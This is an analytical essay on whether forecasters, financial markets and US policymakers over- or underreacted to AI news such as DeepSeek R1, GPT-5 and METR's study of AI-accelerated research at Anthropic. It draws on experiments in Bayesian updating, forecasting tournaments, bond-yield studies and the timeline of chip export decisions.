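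Readers have good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. Anthropic also acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in code per engineer was almost certainly larger than the true gain in productivity.

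Two earlier analyses partly answer Tadepalli. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backward from METR's estimate. For better software alone to double the pace of overall progress, software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The need for experiments limits what extra labor can achieve, so the labor speedup must be roughly the square of that. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimated a labor speedup of about tenfold, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend, which Tadepalli disputes.

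In the other analysis, *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argued that anyone who doubts AI caused the speedup has to explain it some other way. If research effort did not grow faster, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would itself make self-accelerating AI more plausible. Davidson made an exception for a large increase in hiring or experimental compute, which is the explanation Tadepalli proposed. Davidson moved strongly toward shorter timelines but only moderately toward thinking that progress would keep accelerating after AI took over AI research, because a shortage of compute could still limit it.

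Experimental compute is probably the most serious objection, and Anthropic could settle it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates its computing and gives a first snapshot. A history of the same figures could show whether experimental compute has grown faster than before, which can't be determined from one snapshot.

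### How this evidence compares with R1 and GPT-5

| | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | METR's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable beforehand? | Not after V3 | No, it was close to the long-run trend | Yes for many outside forecasters, less so for people who believed Anthropic |
| Well measured? | Not at launch, and later only roughly | Fairly, with an error of about half a doubling | Partly: METR had unusual access, but its range is wide and the best evidence is secret |
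| Bears on the step to AGI? | Hardly | Indirectly, through the pace of progress | Directly on automating AI research, less on other expert work |
| Warranted change in an AGI forecast | Almost none | A few weeks | Several months or more, depending on how soon AGI would follow automated research |

METR's study therefore justified a much larger update than either launch, but probably a smaller one than the AI Futures Project made. A Bayes factor of about 3 seems reasonable, similar to the one for a 10% chance of a false alarm. It would raise a 15% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 to about 35%, while a factor of 1.3, the strength of GPT-5's result, would raise it only to 19%. Mowshowitz reached a similar estimate, putting the chance below 50% but not far below. He thought some people were overreacting, while others were making changes they should have made months earlier.

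## How forecasters, markets and experimental subjects respond to news

To judge whether someone overreacted to METR's study, or to a launch, we need to know what the right reaction was. This is easy in a laboratory, because the experimenter decides how strong the evidence is and can compare each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Outside the laboratory, researchers can wait for the outcome and score the forecasts for accuracy, but they need many events, because something with a 20% chance can still happen. They can also check whether a forecaster's revisions are usually followed by more in the same direction, which means the first ones were too small, or are usually reversed, which means they were too large.

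AGI forecasts are hard to judge in any of these ways because AGI has not arrived, nobody knows exactly how strong the evidence from a launch is, and all the forecasters are predicting the same event. So much of the best evidence about overreaction comes from research on card decks, geopolitics, sports and share prices.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in mirrored proportions. Each person was shown the proportions, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that the computer had picked each deck. Accurate estimates improved their odds of a bonus.

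The experiment used cards with 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest should have moved someone from 50% to 50.5%, and the strongest from 50% to about 95%. People treated the weakest evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and they reacted too little to the strongest. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a card that should have moved them from 50% to 64%, a Bayes factor of about 1.8.

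On average, people in the experiment responded to evidence of strength S (the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor) as if its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table applies this formula to some of the Bayes factors estimated for AI news. The last Bayes factor in the table represents slightly stronger evidence than any in the experiment.

| Evidence | Bayes factor | Correct move from 50% | Typical move from 50% |
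|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest card in the experiment | 1.02 | 50.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5's score, for the slower trend over the faster one | 1.3 | 57% | 58% |
| METR's study of Anthropic | 3 | 75% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3, for a six-month lag over 18 months | 25 | 96% | 90% |

An error of one or two percentage points is much too small to explain why people took GPT-5 for a plateau. But the subjects knew what was in each deck, whereas people judging a launch have to guess how strong the evidence is. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how strong evidence is even when they have the numbers, so they lean toward a strength that seems typical. In their model, greater uncertainty makes both errors larger. People should therefore do worse with launches than with cards, although the experiment can't show how much worse.

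The subjects also misjudged which evidence was worth buying. When they could buy up to three cards, most bought at least one even when the cards were too weak to justify the price. When the cards were strong enough that buying all three was the best choice, 81% bought fewer. With practice over 12 rounds, people came closer to the right answer with both weak and strong evidence.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where people had real money at stake. They studied more than 20,000 sporting events and over four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The option prices imply probabilities for where the index will be on a future date. Those probabilities moved too much when the date was months away and a day's news had little bearing on the outcome, but about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks, when news had a lot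 of bearing. News about AGI is probably more like the news from months before the date, because most of it has little bearing on an event that may be years away.

### The forecasters who did best

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, recruited thousands of volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Each season, it named the top 2% superforecasters. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, analyzed over 400,000 of the volunteers' forecasts on almost 500 questions.

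They scored each forecast by 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster had given to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that gave the actual outcome no chance scores 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. They also measured how often each person's forecasts changed and by how much. For example, someone who gave a Syrian president a 25% chance of losing power, then 45%, then 9%, made changes of 20 and 36 points, an average of 28.

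The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts, while the least skilled tended either to re-enter their first answer or to make rare, large revisions. One would expect this if most news is weak evidence. It suggests that a forecaster who moves from 30% to 32% after a launch is usually doing better than one who waits a year and then jumps to 50%.

Making small changes is not enough to make a forecaster accurate. People who made small changes were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. A forecaster who started with a bad estimate and moved it two points at a time would stay wrong for a long time. There is some evidence that small changes themselves help, because training in probability improved accuracy partly by making people's changes smaller. Forecasters whose changes are small on average can still make an occasional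 large one when the evidence is decisive.

### Testing beliefs without knowing the answer

Augenblick also worked with Matthew Rabin on a test that needs neither the outcome nor the strength of the evidence. Its principle is that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something, and so should be getting more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the two quantities for a probability p:

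movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all the changes

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because the expected change in belief is zero. If p₀ is the old belief and p₁ the new one, the average of p₁ is p₀, so the average of the movement, (p₁ − p₀)², is the average of p₁² minus p₀². The average fall in uncertainty, from p₀ − p₀² to p₁ − p₁², is the same amount.

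Two coin tosses give a simple check. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, and the total movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

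Now take an invented forecaster who keeps revising the probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030.

| Date | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 30% | | 0.21 |
| After DeepSeek R1 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| After GPT-5 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| After Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| After METR's study of Anthropic | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The movement from the forecaster's four revisions adds up to 0.10, but their uncertainty has risen by 0.04. Overreaction produces this pattern of repeated revisions that leave a forecaster less sure than at the start.

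It is still very weak evidence against this forecaster, because a rational person can also get two years of conflicting news. Over the whole life of the question, until AGI arrives or 2030 ends, movement should average 0.21. Since movement can't be negative, it can reach 20 times that average, or 4.2, in at most 5% of cases. The forecaster would need more than 100 swings of 20 points to reach 4.2. Augenblick and Rabin's more elaborate methods lower the threshold from 5 to 2.69 for a belief that starts at 50%. Their simulations suggest the true figure is about 1.31, which would still take 33 such swings. Too little movement in a single series can't prove anything, because a rational person might learn the answer through a long run of tiny steps. Greenblatt's revisions, from 25% to 15% and back up to 26%, amount to a movement of only 0.02.

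Combining many series makes the test far more powerful. As a rule of thumb, their total movement should be at least 3, which would take 30 series like the invented one. But 30 AGI forecasters would all be reacting to the same launches, so their series would not be 30 independent tests. Most forecasters also publish a median year instead of a probability for a fixed date, and the test cannot be applied to a median without information about how uncertain the forecaster was. A median can rationally shift by ten years if the possible dates are spread over a century.

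Geopolitical forecasts are more suitable. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 events and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much for one event tended to do so for others. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test on average, but Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler later found that a market can pass on average even when its prices move too much early in an event and too little near the end.

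### AGI dates went out and came back

During 2025, most of the well-known people who revised their AGI dates moved them later, including Dario Amodei, Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The Metaculus forecast also moved later, while the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. The trend reversed between January and April 2026, when Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who moved their dates earlier.

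These shifts may be weak evidence that forecasters overreacted to a dull year and then corrected themselves. The forecasters read the same news and often one another, so five people moving together may be little more evidence than one. They also used different definitions of AGI, and some changed definitions between forecasts. The Metaculus forecast can move because new people have joined, even if no individual has changed their mind.

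Medians tend to drift later as time passes without AGI, so some of the move to later dates in 2025 could have happened without any bad news. Time passing can't explain the move to earlier dates in 2026, which must have come from news or from a change in how people interpreted it.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares Metaculus's median AGI date before and after 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. The median moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13. This near-even split fits the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, but it does not show that the revisions were the right size.

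### Scoring the forecasts about AI

AGI forecasts can't yet be checked, but people have also predicted test scores, revenue and other outcomes that are now known. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most had experience in AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
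|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
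| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall but far off on Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, puzzled the reviewer, who doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit implied a maximum score of around 84%, which makes faulty questions a more likely explanation.

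Revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year, was the biggest surprise. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be chance. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about whose AGI date to believe, since people who agree about the scores can still disagree about how much further AI has to go after reaching them.

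Forecasters looked worse in a later, broader comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they had said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

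The largest misses were in math. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In August 2025, Todd also predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI was at 40% at the end of 2025 and at 94% by September 2026. The 421 people in the earlier survey had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so they were more optimistic than Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel of forecasters making the August predictions.

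That helps explain why the two reviews reached different conclusions. The survey attracted people who already expected fast progress, and it ended before the jump in 2026. Todd included superforecasters and the public, who mostly had not expected it. There are also fewer separate misses than it seems, because one unusually fast year for AI will make forecasts of math, programming and revenue all too low, and a forecaster who was wrong about the pace will seem to have made five mistakes instead of one. Forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, so they mostly underestimated what AI could do and what people would pay for it.

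Todd attributes the errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points, which understates early progress on a hard test. After correcting both mistakes late in 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise in forecasting a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, a figure that soon looked too low. The best time horizon in January was about five hours. Doubling every 212 days would have raised it to about 19 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 131 days to about 42 hours. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra knew that the recent pace might be faster but went only a little above the slower trend. Neither forecaster was foolish to average the two trends, which is reasonable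 when the evidence for them is balanced. But each new result on the faster trend should have moved the average closer to it, and many forecasters seem to have adjusted too slowly.

### Nvidia's worst day

Financial markets react within minutes, and investors lose money when they are wrong, so the market response to a launch might be a better guide than any forecaster's. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss ever for an American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in the chip companies Broadcom and TSMC also fell sharply (Fortune, 2025).

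Investors feared that if good AI was cheap to build, Nvidia's customers would buy fewer chips, but that did not happen. By June, analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet to raise their capital spending from $310 billion to about $350 billion (Vlastelica (2025), *Nvidia breakout puts $4 trillion market value within reach*). On 25 June Nvidia's shares closed at $154.31, above their previous record of $149.43 from 6 January (Leswing, *Nvidia shares hit record as AI chipmaker again becomes world's most valuable*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an interest in reassuring investors, had already said in February that they had misread R1 (Nolan (2025), *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*).

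Nvidia's recovery is weaker evidence of overreaction than it looks. Suppose a spending slump would have halved the company's value. A 17% fall then means that investors raised the chance of a slump by about 34 percentage points. If the true chance was 34%, there was a 66% chance of no slump, compared with 95% if the true chance was 5%. The absence of a slump was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower figure. Tariffs, export controls and new orders also affected the price between January and June, so the recovery doesn't only reflect investors changing their minds about R1.

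The timing of the fall is the better argument that investors overreacted. DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December and R1 a week before the fall, so little new information about chip demand became available on 27 January.

Investors were judging Nvidia's profits, so its shares might have fallen just as far if R1 had convinced everyone that AGI was both closer and cheaper.

### A record close for GPT-5

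The stock market showed no sign of a plateau in August. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index closed at a record on the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Horner (2025), in *Dow Tumbles on Tariff Fatigue; Nasdaq Marks Record Close*, attributed this to news that companies building in the United States would escape a tariff on chips. The index set another record the next day, for which McCandless (2025), in *Stocks Secure Best Week in a Month; Nasdaq Hits Record Close*, gave Apple much of the credit. The S&P 500 reached a new high on 27 August (Veiga, 2025, *The S&P 500 hit an all-time high just before Nvidia earnings*).

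If investors had concluded that AI had stopped improving, technology shares would probably have fallen, so a large change in their beliefs is unlikely. The tariff news would have hidden the effect of a small one. Investors may also have expected GPT-5 to sell well whether or not it brought AGI closer.

### Bond yields around 30 releases

Andrews and Farboodi averaged over many launches because there is always other news on any single day. They chose government bonds because a share price mixes beliefs about the economy with beliefs about one company's profits. In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so either belief should raise interest rates. Greater uncertainty about the future should lower rates, because it makes people want safe assets.

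Their sample covers releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including GPT-5 but not R1. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, the result was significant over a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release (p = 0.039) but not over 30 (p = 0.13).

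Yields fell mainly around the 17 dates when the Metaculus AGI forecast moved earlier. Those falls were significant over both windows (p = 0.007 and p = 0.04), while yields did not move detectably around the other 13 dates. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 showed much of a pattern in either group.

This is suggestive evidence that investors treat AI progress as important for the whole economy. Andrews and Farboodi first reported the result using only launches in 2023 and 2024, and it held when another year was added. But 16 of the 30 launch dates are in 2025, so even with the shorter window, the average trading day that year fell within about two launch windows at once. The regression separates overlapping launches only by assuming that their effects add together and are the same for every launch.

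The choice of launches also matters. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so there was almost no overall effect. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between launches that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi report that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample changed little, so the disagreement may depend on which other releases are included.

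Even if the fall is real, it is unclear what investors believed. A simple economic model can explain the fall only if the average launch lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 launches, this adds up to 1.5 points of growth or almost three points of yearly probability. It would be strange for investors to become that much more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, in response to launches that mostly made AGI look closer.

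Yields could also fall because investors become more optimistic about growth. AI might enrich people who save most of what they gain, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Or it might make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully accounted for it. But safer debt should also have made insurance against an American default cheaper, and the price of that insurance barely moved around the launches.

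The same fall in yields could therefore mean that investors expect more growth or less. It can't be converted into a date for AGI, because a bond price combines beliefs about growth, catastrophe, inflation, government debt and who will own the gains. Companies' spending is somewhat easier to interpret. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would risk bankruptcy at their planned rate of spending unless profits grew to match. Their executives evidently expect AI to earn a great deal, but it could do so for years without being AGI.

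### Overreacting to launches, underreacting to the trend

The experiments suggest that people overreact to weak evidence, and a launch is usually weak evidence. If people overreacted to every launch, their forecasts should run ahead of the trend, which consists largely of launches. But Todd's scoring suggests that their forecasts lagged behind it.

Part of the answer is that different people often made different mistakes. The investors who sold Nvidia in January were worried about chip sales, and the superforecasters who underestimated AI progress in math may have paid no attention to GPT-5. Anyone who took GPT-5 as a sign of a plateau gave too much weight to one middling score and too little to years of growth, and both mistakes make forecasts of AI progress too slow.

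One person can also make both mistakes by giving too little weight to what they already believed, which Augenblick and Rabin call base-rate neglect. This person changes their mind more than a rational person would and still ends up less certain, because they underweight earlier evidence each time they update.

Suppose two people start at 50% on whether AI is on the faster of two trends. They see ten independent results that each favor the faster trend by 1.3 to 1, then one that favors the slower trend by the same amount. The first person uses Bayes' rule. The second forgets half of the earlier evidence, measured in log odds, before updating correctly on each new result.

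| | Uses Bayes' rule | Forgets half each time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After ten results for the faster trend | 93% | 63% |
| After one result against it | 91% | 50% |

The forgetful person underreacts to the trend, reaching only 63% after ten results that should have brought them to 93%. They then overreact to a single disappointing result, falling back to where they started, while the other person moves by two points. Real launches share some errors, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent results, but the two people would still differ in this way.

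No experiment has shown that people forget AI results at close to this rate. But such forgetting could easily have affected reactions to GPT-5, because most of the progress since GPT-4 had come with earlier models that people no longer thought of as news. In the card experiment, subjects who saw three cards at once gave them less weight than a single card that was as informative as all three together, so people may also underrate a long series of results even when they can see all of it.

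## Whether policymakers changed their minds or used the news

Unlike people who forget old evidence and overreact to new evidence, an official who cites a launch may not have changed their mind. The launch may just help them argue for a policy they already favored. If so, listeners who take the speech as a report of the official's beliefs will wrongly conclude that the official overreacted. Judging how policymakers responded to R1 and GPT-5 therefore requires separating what they said, what they believed and what they did.

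Policymakers' beliefs are mostly not on record, so we have to infer them from statements and decisions. Statements are weak evidence because politicians choose their words for an audience. Decisions are better evidence because officials have to give something up to make them, although they also make them for reasons of trade, money and rivalry within the government. The most useful check is the date, since a launch can't have caused a decision that came before it.

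### After R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Any difference between American policy before and after R1 could therefore come from the change of president.

Some of the new policy came too early to be a response to R1. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order. The next day, 21 January, in his *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he promoted a program of private investment that Meyer put at $500 billion. On 23 January he signed a new order that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended requirements for safety testing. The alarm about DeepSeek reached the stock market only the following week.

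Trump made his "wake-up call" remark on 27 January, in a speech to House Republicans. He was less alarmed than the phrase suggests, since he also thought a faster and cheaper way of building AI could be good for the United States (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*). Meyer thought the administration had been as unprepared for DeepSeek as investors were. Also on 27 January, Sacks posted that R1 showed the race would be competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision Trump had made on the day R1 came out.

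The decision that people most often trace to R1 concerns Nvidia's H20, then the most powerful AI chip that American companies could legally sell to China. Nvidia had designed it to comply with earlier limits, and DeepSeek was among its users. Soon after the market fell, Arab News carried a report that Trump's officials were considering restrictions on the H20. According to the report, the talks were at a very early stage and the idea dated from Biden's presidency. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) added that some of Biden's national security staff had wanted to restrict Nvidia's China chips before leaving office, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had declined.

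The government then reversed its plan several times. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the restrictions had been months in the making and were almost ready, but that the White House had put them on hold. Nvidia's chief executive had just attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club, and the company had promised new investment in American data centers. According to Verdict, the government told Nvidia that same day that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

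R1 may still have affected the April decision. A plan that failed under Biden succeeded under Trump, and DeepSeek was part of the argument for it. In February, after R1's success, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls on the H20. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that believed the supercomputer DeepSeek used to train V3 probably breached existing rules. Suppose the restrictions had a 40% chance of going ahead without R1 and a 60% chance with it. Given that they went ahead, the chance that R1 made the difference would be one in three.

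But R1 can't explain why the government changed course again in July. By METR's measure, DeepSeek was about as far behind American companies in May as it had been in December. An administration acting on its beliefs about Chinese AI would have had little reason to restrict the chip in April and lift the restriction in July.

### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and two days later Sacks posted that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. By then most of the policy that fits his view was already in place. The White House had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Transformer quoted Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, as saying that Trump's speech announcing the plan also called for a federal framework that would override state AI laws.

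The 15% deal became public only days after GPT-5's launch, but the government had already agreed in July to let the sales resume. Transformer reported that White House technology staff had apparently not vetted the revenue-sharing proposal and that some officials were thinking of resigning over it, so the deal is unlikely to have come from a careful reading of GPT-5's scores. In December, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he did so because Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei already offered comparable systems, which made selling the H200 seem less risky.

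Members of Congress were mostly arguing about issues that didn't require a view on when AGI would arrive. In the week after GPT-5 launched, representatives from both parties criticized the chip deal as bad policy or questioned its legal basis. Hawley opened an investigation into Meta, whose internal rules had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Ted Cruz was reportedly drafting a bill to let companies that use AI apply for exemptions from regulations.

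| Date | Action | Did it begin before the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump replaces Biden's AI order | Yes, before R1 became widely known |
| 21 January 2025 | Trump promotes $500 billion of AI infrastructure | Yes, before R1 became widely known |
| 9 April 2025 | Government requires a license for H20 sales | Yes, some of Biden's staff had wanted limits |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to allow H20 sales again | Yes, before GPT-5 |
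| 23 July 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Yes, before GPT-5 |
| August 2025 | Trump agrees to take 15% of chip sales | Partly: the sales had approval before GPT-5, but the deal was new |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Neither launch explains it; officials cited Huawei |
| 2026 | White House opposes wider access to Anthropic's Mythos | No, this reversed earlier policy |

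Dates can rule out GPT-5 as a cause of these actions, but they can't show which actions it prevented. Transformer had raised the concern that officials would feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. If they did, there would be no record of the testing programs and laws that nobody proposed as a result.

The last row of the table is the clearest case of a launch changing policy. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview of Mythos and wanted to extend it to 120. Platformer reported that the White House objected because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws in software. The same administration had ended safety testing requirements in its first week. But it may also have had motives other than a change in belief. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and worried that the company would lack the computing power to serve government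 customers. The staff had also changed. Sacks had left his post in March, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of him.

Officials could also understand the danger from Mythos without forecasting anything, because they only had to believe that it could already break into computer systems. With R1 and GPT-5, they had to guess what a model implied about a rival country or a distant date, and wishful thinking can influence such guesses more easily.

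### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning occurs when people's wishes affect how they judge evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it in a way that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer, so they search their memories and the evidence for a justification. A model launch makes one easy to find, because it comes with dozens of scores, a price, a name and thousands of opinions.

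Motivated reasoning is hard to prove. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies with opposite findings on whether the death penalty deters murder. The students thought the study that agreed with them was better, and many reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards. But some of this could be reasonable, because a person with good grounds for a belief should suspect a mistake when a single study contradicts it.

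Michael Thaler, who also worked on the card-deck experiment, found a way around this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked about a thousand Americans factual questions on political topics such as crime, immigration and climate change. Each person gave a median guess, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message had an equal chance of coming from a source that sent only true messages or one that sent only false ones, and people estimated the chance that theirs came from the truthful source.

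The right answer is always 50%. Someone whose median guess is 100 thinks the true number is as likely to be higher as lower, so both sources are equally likely to tell them "higher". A strong prior belief doesn't change this, because the median already takes it into account. Yet people rated the source roughly nine percentage points more trustworthy when its message suited their political party. If that gap is centered on 50%, it amounts to treating an uninformative message as evidence with a Bayes factor of about 1.2. GPT-5's time horizon was evidence with a factor of only about 1.3, so a bias of that size could nearly cancel its effect or nearly double it.

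Thaler's subjects had no policies to defend and no employers to please, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among officials. Observers can't control the evidence as carefully outside the laboratory, but they can ask three questions. Did the person hold the position before the launch? Would the opposite result have moved them as far the other way? Did they change back when later evidence pointed the other way? One bad answer doesn't prove much, since people often hold a position before a launch because it is correct. Someone with bad answers to all three is probably using the news to support a view they already held.

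### Sacks

Sacks held his position well before GPT-5. In January 2025 he was already defending the removal of Biden's rules, and he was prominent in a White House that treated AI as a commercial race.

The launches of R1 and GPT-5 are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether policymakers changed their minds or used the news. R1 seemed to show AI advancing quickly in China, while GPT-5 seemed to show it slowing down in America. Sacks treated both as reasons for light regulation, R1 because the competition was tough and GPT-5 because the feared takeoff had not come. Each argument can be sound on its own, since they concern different beliefs, but if opposite-looking results lead to the same policy, neither result is likely to be the reason for it.

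In his favor, he did describe an outcome that would have counted against him. According to Axios, he told his followers that the race could change, and that so far it had avoided "a monopolistic outcome" in which one entity held all the power. But his prediction could fail only once a company had pulled far ahead, when it might be too late to respond.

Sacks's later statements show little sign that he changed his mind. In November 2025, he blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Two months later, he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Bove 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In August 2026, after Mythos and a year of fast progress, he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to a Fortune headline, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the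 American offices that license drivers. Sacks could oppose regulation for many reasons unrelated to the speed of AI, but he should have revisited the factual claim that the doomers had been proved wrong.

### Both sides of the export control debate

Supporters and opponents of chip export controls both said R1 proved them right. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations described the two groups in Froman's collection of comments. The "downplayers" thought that DeepSeek had relied on a hidden supply of advanced chips and that controls would matter more as AI needed more computing power. The "hypers" thought that DeepSeek had either obtained chips despite the controls or found ways to do without them, and that the controls were a mistake either way.

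Both sides had taken their positions before R1 came out. Amodei had called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier, and Nvidia had attacked Biden's last set of chip rules that same month. If R1 had been poor, both could still have defended those positions. Supporters could have said the controls were working, and opponents could have said China was too far behind to justify losing the sales.

Believing that the controls work is different from believing that they should be tighter. A strong Chinese model can reasonably make someone less confident that existing controls have worked and more willing to tighten them, but it cannot also be evidence that they have worked. Amodei avoided this contradiction by arguing that the controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, so a good model built with thousands hardly tested them. If he was right, R1 should have barely changed anyone's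 view of the controls, even among people who wanted more of them.

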